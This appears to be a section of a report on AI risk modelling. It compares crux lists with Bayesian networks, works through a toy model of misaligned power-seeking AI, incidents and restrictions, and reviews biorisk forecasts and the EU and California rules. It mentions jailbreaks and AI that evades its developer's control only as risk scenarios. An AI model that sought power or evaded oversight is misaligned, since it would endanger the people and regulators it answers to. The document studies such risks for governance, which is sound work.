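A crux list gives the effect of each answer separately, and the effects may not combine in an obvious way. In the four-node example, a serious incident multiplies the chance of catastrophe by 1.57, strong restrictions multiply it by 0.50, and the absence of restrictions multiplies it by 1.15. Someone who has only these figures and learns both answers may simply multiply the two that apply.

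| What happens | Multiplying the separate effects | Network |
|---|---|---|
| An incident, then restrictions | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| An incident, but no restrictions | 16.1% | 22.5% |
| No incident, but restrictions | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Neither | 7.5% | 7.1% |

The largest error is in the second row, where governments fail to act after a warning. On its own, the absence of restrictions is only mildly worrying, partly because it suggests that no incident has happened. Once people know about an incident, that reassurance no longer applies, but the multiplier still includes it.

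Asking about every combination of cruxes would capture their joint effects, but it requires many more estimates. For 13 yes-or-no cruxes, a person can state the separate effects with 27 numbers, one for the overall estimate and two for each crux. Covering every combination takes 16,383. A network of the same 13 questions and the outcome, with at most three parents for each node, needs no more than 112. The network can therefore record joint effects with far fewer numbers, provided that the missing arrows really can be left out.

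Separate answers can also contradict each other. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent conditional estimates. Their answers implied that a crux and extinction happening together was more likely than extinction alone, so the survey software prompted them to revise. This contradiction can't arise in a network that calculates the overall probability from its tables.

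The other weakness of a list is that it contains only the questions its contributors thought to ask, so it depends on who they were. Of the 21 experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed, 13 put extinction from AI by 2100 above 10% and only one put it below 1%. Fifteen named warning signs directly related to alignment. When a member of the team compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas about alignment with the questions on forecasting platforms, 17 were mostly or entirely missing, so a list drawn from popular questions would have left them out. A list from less worried experts might have left out others. Full models can also omit things, but working backwards from each node prompts the builder to look for other causes.

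The network's column in the table above is correct only if all nine of the network's numbers are correct. Using the ranges from the section on uncertainty, the probability of misaligned AI could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe with misaligned AI and no restrictions could be from 0.1 to 0.7. The 22.5% in the second row could then be as low as 2.5% or as high as 52.5%. The 6.4 points gained by modelling the joint effect are a small improvement compared with this 50-point range, and the decimal place is meaningless.

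So the arrows are most valuable where people know the inputs fairly well. For a node like M, a second decimal place or a more detailed table helps little without better evidence. A list of cruxes can also look more precise than it is, since a figure such as 6.34% may rest largely on one person's opinion.

### People, hours and numbers

The amount of work a project takes depends more on how much it measures than on which approach it uses. The table covers only the people who supplied ideas and estimates. For *Conditional Trees*, we added the interview time to the time participants were meant to spend on each question. For the adversarial collaboration, we multiplied the median hours on each side by 11 people, so both totals are rough.

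| Project | People | Their time | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | 1, before reviews | Not reported | 6 credences |
| *Conditional Trees* | 24 interviewees, then 19 raters | About 110 hours | Ideas for 75 questions, and careful ratings of 23 questions, 10 of them from existing platforms |
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 | About 1,200 hours | Ratings of 33 candidate cruxes |
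| SaferAI's ransomware model | 9 | Up to a month, part-time | 50 best guesses each, then revisions |

A list of cruxes is quick to make only if nobody ranks them. Two people can look for a double crux in one conversation. Measuring how much each crux matters to a group took far longer, and the adversarial collaboration used about ten times as many hours as *Conditional Trees*. Much of that time was spent on research and argument, which a modeller who only wants a list could skip.

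The totals leave out the organisers' work. For *Conditional Trees*, eight people turned the interviewees' ideas into questions. The experts were willing to suggest questions but much less keen to rate them, so each rated only three or six. A good rating requires careful reading, some research and two forecasts, and experts have less practice at this than superforecasters do.

Full models take a lot of work when builders fill in the tables. Carlsmith needed only six numbers because he put most of the detail into his written argument. The ransomware model needed 450 best guesses before revisions and covered one of nine scenarios. The MTAIR team supplied few numbers, so its effort can't be compared with the effort a finished model takes.

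Automation has greatly reduced the work of writing forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues built a system that drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other AI agents checked the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could later find the answer, leaving 1,499. The process took less than a week. About 4% of the questions turned out to be unanswerable, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

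But the filters select clear, non-trivial questions and don't measure whether an answer would change anyone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Both crux lists and networks most need conditional questions, which Bosse and colleagues leave to future work.

Automation also reduces the time people spend finding out what happened. A person took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question, even with AI assistance, so people would have needed about 325 hours to resolve all 1,499. AI agents resolved them with an error rate of about 5%. They had most trouble confirming that something obscure had *not* happened, because a search that finds nothing proves little. Many cruxes about AI risk will need that kind of confirmation. For example, an agent would find no trace of an undisclosed incident inside a company.

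The main saving for full models is in elicitation, since simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios. Much of the remaining cost is in checking those estimates. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which language models' estimates were biased towards familiar contexts and inconsistent between models. They add that policymakers may distrust such estimates even when they are as good as human ones, because human experts have an institutional standing that software lacks. Data on attacks without AI will probably become scarcer, so modellers may also have to recruit volunteers and run trials to learn how much difference AI makes. Those trials will still take people, time and money, even if the other estimates become cheaper.

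## Choosing actions: informative questions and effective levers

Anyone deciding what to do about AI risk needs to know how each option would change the risk. A ranking of questions by informativeness does not provide that, because an answer can greatly change a risk estimate without giving anyone a way to reduce the risk.

### Observing a node and setting it

The table gives the probability of catastrophe in the four-node example, whose numbers are all invented. The middle columns give the probability when someone learns a node's value, and the last two give it when someone sets that value from outside.

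| Node | Learned to be true | Learned to be false | Set to true | Set to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: AI is misaligned and seeks power | 29.8% | 0% | 29.8% | 0% |
| W: a serious public incident occurs | 14.1% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 11.1% |
| R: governments impose strong restrictions | 4.5% | 10.3% | 3.0% | 12.0% |

Observing and setting agree for M, which has no parents, but for W they point in opposite directions. Seeing an incident raises the probability of catastrophe from 8.9% to 14.1%, since the evidence of misalignment outweighs the restrictions that the incident prompts. Now suppose that researchers stage a public demonstration of what a dangerous AI system could do, and that it alarms governments as much as a real incident would. The demonstration does not affect whether AI is misaligned, so M stays at 0.3 while restrictions become more likely:

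0.3 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.075, or 7.5%.

Someone who relied on the 14.1% figure would cancel a demonstration that makes catastrophe less likely. Someone could also make the opposite mistake and favor secrecy because a period without incidents is reassuring. If companies kept every incident secret, the risk would rise to 11.1%.

Restrictions are the least informative of the three nodes. Learning whether they are in force removes 0.7% of the uncertainty about catastrophe, compared with 22.9% for M, the most informative node. Yet a government that imposes restrictions cuts the risk to 3%, compared with 12% if it rules them out. Nobody can set M to false directly. Research might make misalignment less likely, but it would have to lower the probability of M from 0.3 to 0.10 to reduce the risk as much as restrictions do.

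Conditional forecasts alone do not reveal this. If asked for the chance of catastrophe with and without restrictions, a forecaster who accepts the example will correctly answer 4.5% and 10.3%. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, while the effect of the policy is 9 points. Correct forecasts can even make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose incidents were a better sign of misalignment, with a probability of 0.9 if M is true and 0.05 if not, and governments reacted to them more reliably, imposing restrictions with a probability of 0.9 after an incident and 0.05 otherwise. The correct conditional forecasts would then be 7.9% with restrictions and 3.2% without. Imposing restrictions would still cut the risk from 12% to 3%, because these changes do not alter the effect of restrictions on a misaligned system.

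Better questions can solve the problem. In the example, restrictions and misalignment go together only because of incidents. A forecaster can therefore estimate the effect of restrictions separately for worlds with and without an incident, then average the results using the 0.32 chance of one:

- with restrictions: 0.32 × 5.6% + 0.68 × 1.8% = 3.0%;
- without restrictions: 0.32 × 22.5% + 0.68 × 7.1% = 12.0%.

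Statisticians call this adjustment. It is a simple case of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods for predicting the effects of interventions, which Jackson and colleagues list in their workshop report among the foundations of AI risk modelling. The forecaster needs five numbers instead of two, and also has to know that incidents are the right thing to adjust for. If restrictions caused incidents instead of the reverse, the same averaging could give a wrong answer. So anyone choosing a policy from a list of cruxes has to draw at least the part of the graph around that policy.

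### What an answer is worth to someone deciding

The value of information for a decision, unlike for a forecast, is how much the information should improve the outcome of someone's choice, so it also depends on what the options cost.

Suppose that a government can impose strong restrictions now, at a cost of 0.07 of the loss from a catastrophe. Otherwise it leaves matters to take their course, in which case restrictions may still come about in the usual way. To keep the sums short, the cost counts only if this government decides to impose the restrictions itself. Its expected loss is then

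- 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10 if it acts now;
- 0.0894 if it leaves matters alone.

On present information, it should not act. But if it can wait to see whether an incident occurs, it may do better. After an incident, the expected loss is 0.07 + 0.0563 = 0.1263 if it imposes restrictions and 0.1406 if it does not, so it should impose them. After a quiet period it should still leave matters alone. Waiting therefore changes the decision only if there is an incident, and the information is worth

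0.32 × (0.1406 − 0.1263) = 0.0046

of the loss from a catastrophe. A government that put that loss at $100 trillion should value the chance to wait at about $460 billion.

If restrictions cost only 0.03, the government should impose them today, and neither an incident nor a quiet period would change that decision. Waiting for the news is therefore worth nothing, even if the news would greatly change people's beliefs. The table gives the same calculation for other costs and for learning M itself.

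| Cost of restrictions | Best choice now | After an incident | After a quiet period | Value of learning W | Value of learning M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Impose | Impose | Impose | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | Impose | Impose | Leave | 0.0016 | 0.035 |
| 0.07 | Leave | Impose | Leave | 0.0046 | 0.038 |
| 0.09 | Leave | Leave | Leave | 0 | 0.032 |

News about incidents can affect this decision only if the loss from restrictions is between about 0.048 and 0.084. Asking forecasters how much an incident would change their estimates isn't enough to tell whether the news could affect the decision, because that also depends on how large the loss is and how well restrictions work.

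These figures also assume that restrictions work equally well if delayed. Delay could make them less effective if dangerous systems are already in wide use by the time an incident happens. At a cost of 0.07, waiting has no value once the chance of catastrophe given misaligned AI reaches 12.6% with late restrictions, compared with 10% with early ones. The results also depend on when the cost is counted. If restrictions cost 0.07 whenever they are in force, including when they come about in the usual way, the best choice on present information switches to imposing them now, and waiting is worth 0.010 instead of 0.0046.

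### Choosing research questions

A researcher choosing a topic wants a question that matters to some decision and that a study could answer. M matters to a decision but would be hard for a study to answer, though even an imperfect study may be worth a lot. Suppose a new test would raise an alarm 80% of the time if M is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If restrictions carry a loss of 0.07, the government should impose them only after an alarm. The test is then worth 0.026, more than five times as much as waiting for an incident and about two thirds as much as learning for certain whether M is true.

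The calculation requires a decision to inform, a rough model of that decision's consequences and a guess at how reliable the study would be. A list of cruxes is a good source of candidate questions. Precision matters less here than in most other uses, because a researcher only has to tell a promising question from a poor one.

### Settling a dispute

Two people can use the value of discrimination and the node swap to find which question to argue about. Before they spend weeks on it, they should also check whether their disagreement affects what either of them would do.

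Of the two people who differ only about M, the one who puts it at 0.3 would impose restrictions at any cost below 0.059 of the loss from a catastrophe, and the one who puts it at 0.03 only at a cost below 0.006. If the cost is 0.03, their disagreement about M leads them to prefer different policies, so they have good reason to pursue it. If the cost is 0.07, neither would impose restrictions now. But an incident would raise the first person's limit to 0.084 and the second's only to 0.013, so they would then disagree. People who currently agree on a policy could settle in advance what evidence would make each of them change it.

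### Ranking safeguards

Ranking safeguards requires causal links, because the ranking compares the effects of interventions. It may not require an accurate estimate of total risk, since the workshop report points out that models can disagree about amounts and still put the safeguards in the same order.

The example shows when this works. Both people use the version of the model that adds a 3% chance of catastrophe if AI is not misaligned, for instance through terrorism. Restrictions don't affect that 3%. The total probability of catastrophe is 11.0% for the first person and 3.8% for the second. The table shows how many percentage points each of four measures would take off those totals.

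| Measure | First person (M at 0.3) | Second person (M at 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Impose strong restrictions | 5.94 | 0.59 |
| Fund research that cuts the probability of M by a third | 2.68 | 0.27 |
| Stage a public demonstration | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| Halve the risk from terrorism | 1.05 | 1.46 |

The two people rank the first three measures in the same order, although their figures differ by a factor of ten. All three measures address the same route to catastrophe, so the disagreement about M scales their effects equally. The fourth measure addresses a different route, and one person ranks it last while the other ranks it first. People are therefore most likely to agree on a ranking when the measures address the same danger. A funder dividing money between misalignment and terrorism needs reasonable estimates of the size of each danger.

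The ranking also leaves out cost. If the restrictions cost a hundred times as much as the demonstration, the demonstration reduces the risk far more per pound, and the funder should probably fund the demonstration first.

### A few conditional forecasts as a decision aid

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* shows how much a decision-maker can learn from a small set of conditional forecasts. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then re-estimated it under thirteen scenarios about what language models can do, and under others about safeguards.

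| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on both AI and synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The AI safeguards were a ban on releasing the most advanced models for download and protection against "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other safeguard was a legal duty in major economies for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability added. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, that is at least 850 expected deaths avoided in the year. No one had to build a network to produce this number, which a legislator could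 compare with the cost of screening.

The two influenza rows assume the same AI capability and differ only in the safeguards. This is one of the study's strengths, because governments may be more likely to adopt safeguards when AI is more dangerous, which would otherwise distort the comparison. But a respondent could still imagine that countries introduce screening after a biological scare, in which case the 0.4% partly reflects a more dangerous world and understates what the safeguards achieve.

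The forecast in the virology row is useful for deciding when to worry, but it does not show what a developer should change. The forecast risk is 1.5% if a model matches the virologists, partly because such a model is probably good at much else in biology. If a developer trained its model to fail that particular test, the risk would not drop back to 0.3%.

Most participants in the study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A reader who accepted the experts' judgement about the consequences, if not about the timing, should therefore have raised their estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%. Someone who had only the experts' overall estimate could not have made that correction.

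A follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, concerned a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. Active Site, which ran the trial, wanted forecasters to record in advance how its results would change their estimates of biological risk. After respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates fell within a notably narrower range. They converged more than participants in the adversarial collaboration on extinction did, perhaps because the trial tested one step towards a specific harm. But some of the convergence may have come from seeing one another's forecasts rather than the results.

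### Deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of a 10% chance of catastrophe. The four-node example gives 8.9%, which passes, but with the ranges from the earlier simulation, 36% of the results are above 10%. Before looking at the result, the regulator has to decide how much of that uncertainty to tolerate, or the limit will barely constrain the decision.

AI companies have mostly avoided the difficulty by defining thresholds in terms of what a model can do. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the 2025 definitions in their white paper on cyber risk. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful or what the baseline is. A few were more specific. The developer Magic used a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta referred to flaws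 that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. Almost none of the definitions included a probability, and most classed a model only as above or below the threshold.

The white paper instead proposes making the threshold a node in a Bayesian network. Its sample threshold is that AI changes how attackers operate so much that defenders cannot keep up, or that the threat changes rapidly or dramatically. The paper splits this into narrower subjects and develops one of them, phishing. The nodes in its illustrative network all bear on whether an employee opens a malicious email. Some concern the attack, such as how well AI writes, and others concern the defence, such as how well email filters work. In a complete network, the threshold node could have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", each with a probability, and new evidence about any part of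 the network would update those probabilities.

Figures cited in the white paper show why the same model should include both attack and defence. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If these rates held everywhere and were independent, people would click on about 1.5% of the phishing emails sent to a company with such a filter, and 54% of those sent to a company without one. If half of all companies had the filter (an invented share), the overall rate would be about 28%. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing how many companies use good filters, as well as how persuasive the emails are. The two rates may not be independent, though, since the emails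 that get past a filter could also be the most convincing. Both rates also come from AI systems that are now well out of date.

The network is still a sketch. The paper builds only small illustrative models and doesn't report an overall probability of crossing the threshold. It finds plenty of evidence about phishing but no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and it predicts that filling in the nodes will take the most work. It suggests validating the network by checking, for example, whether it covers every important variable and whether it would have predicted later incidents from the evidence available beforehand. The network addresses the regulator's question more directly than SaferAI's cyber models, which estimate yearly losses from particular attacks, but it is much further from giving an answer.

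A crux list cannot replace such a model, because it shows what would change an estimate but doesn't establish the current one. The regulator can still use the list to decide when to revisit the estimate. No model can determine what level of risk is intolerable. The white paper calls that a societal question and points out that most of the people exposed to cyberattacks don't control the technology.

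Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine risk estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They doubt that developers can give such guarantees for current AI, whose inner workings are opaque, so AI developers would have to rely more on a threshold for estimated risk than those industries do.

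The workshop report warns that using one model to answer several governance questions can systematically distort the results. It also says that thresholds set in advance will probably need simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory research does. Repeatability matters for thresholds because a developer and a regulator should get the same answer from the same evidence.

### What the EU Code and California law require

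The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign can show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

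The relevant text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is Measure 3.3. For each systemic risk that a company identifies, it must

- use risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art;
- build on the risk scenarios it has developed under Measure 2.2;
- take into account the information it has gathered, including from tests of the model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, so there may be no agreed state of the art. *A call for better risk modelling* (Jan and Charbel) goes further and argues that the current state of the art has severe flaws. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative, such as a risk score of "moderate", so the code does not require a Bayesian network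 or even a numerical probability.

A bare list of cruxes would probably still fall short of Measure 3.3. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as combining causal scenarios with estimates of their likelihood and severity, and a ranking of informative questions contains neither. The biorisk study comes much closer because it connects an AI capability to an epidemic of a stated size, with and without safeguards. A company that added the intermediate steps and its own test results would have a reasonable case that it meets the measure, although a regulator could reply that more detailed methods exist.

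The code also makes an exception in its opening principles, which allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. One question could be enough if every route to the harm requires a yes and the answer is clearly no, for example because a model is too weak to help with any step of making a weapon.

Elsewhere in the code, Measure 7.2 requires a company to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for calling a risk acceptable would no longer hold. This description is close to a list of cruxes for the decision to release the AI model. Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, and allows it to use surveys and combined forecasts. Under Measure 4.1, these levels must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the company must leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment. Choosing a sensible margin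 is easier with a probabilistic model that shows how uncertain the result is.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires less. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards based on the results. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The enacted text leaves the thresholds to each developer and does not mention risk modelling, scenarios or probabilities. It is weaker than the Berkeley white paper's description of the law, which has developers setting measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards and disclosure.

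A developer could therefore build the assessment part of its framework around a list of capability cruxes, as long as it states what result would count as crossing each threshold and what it would do then. The law requires the developer to follow its published framework and forbids materially misleading statements about it.

The cruxes would have to concern the outcome the law covers, though. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The questions that McCaslin and colleagues ranked were chosen to be informative about human extinction by 2100, so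 a developer would need to rank them again, or find new ones, for harms on this much smaller scale.
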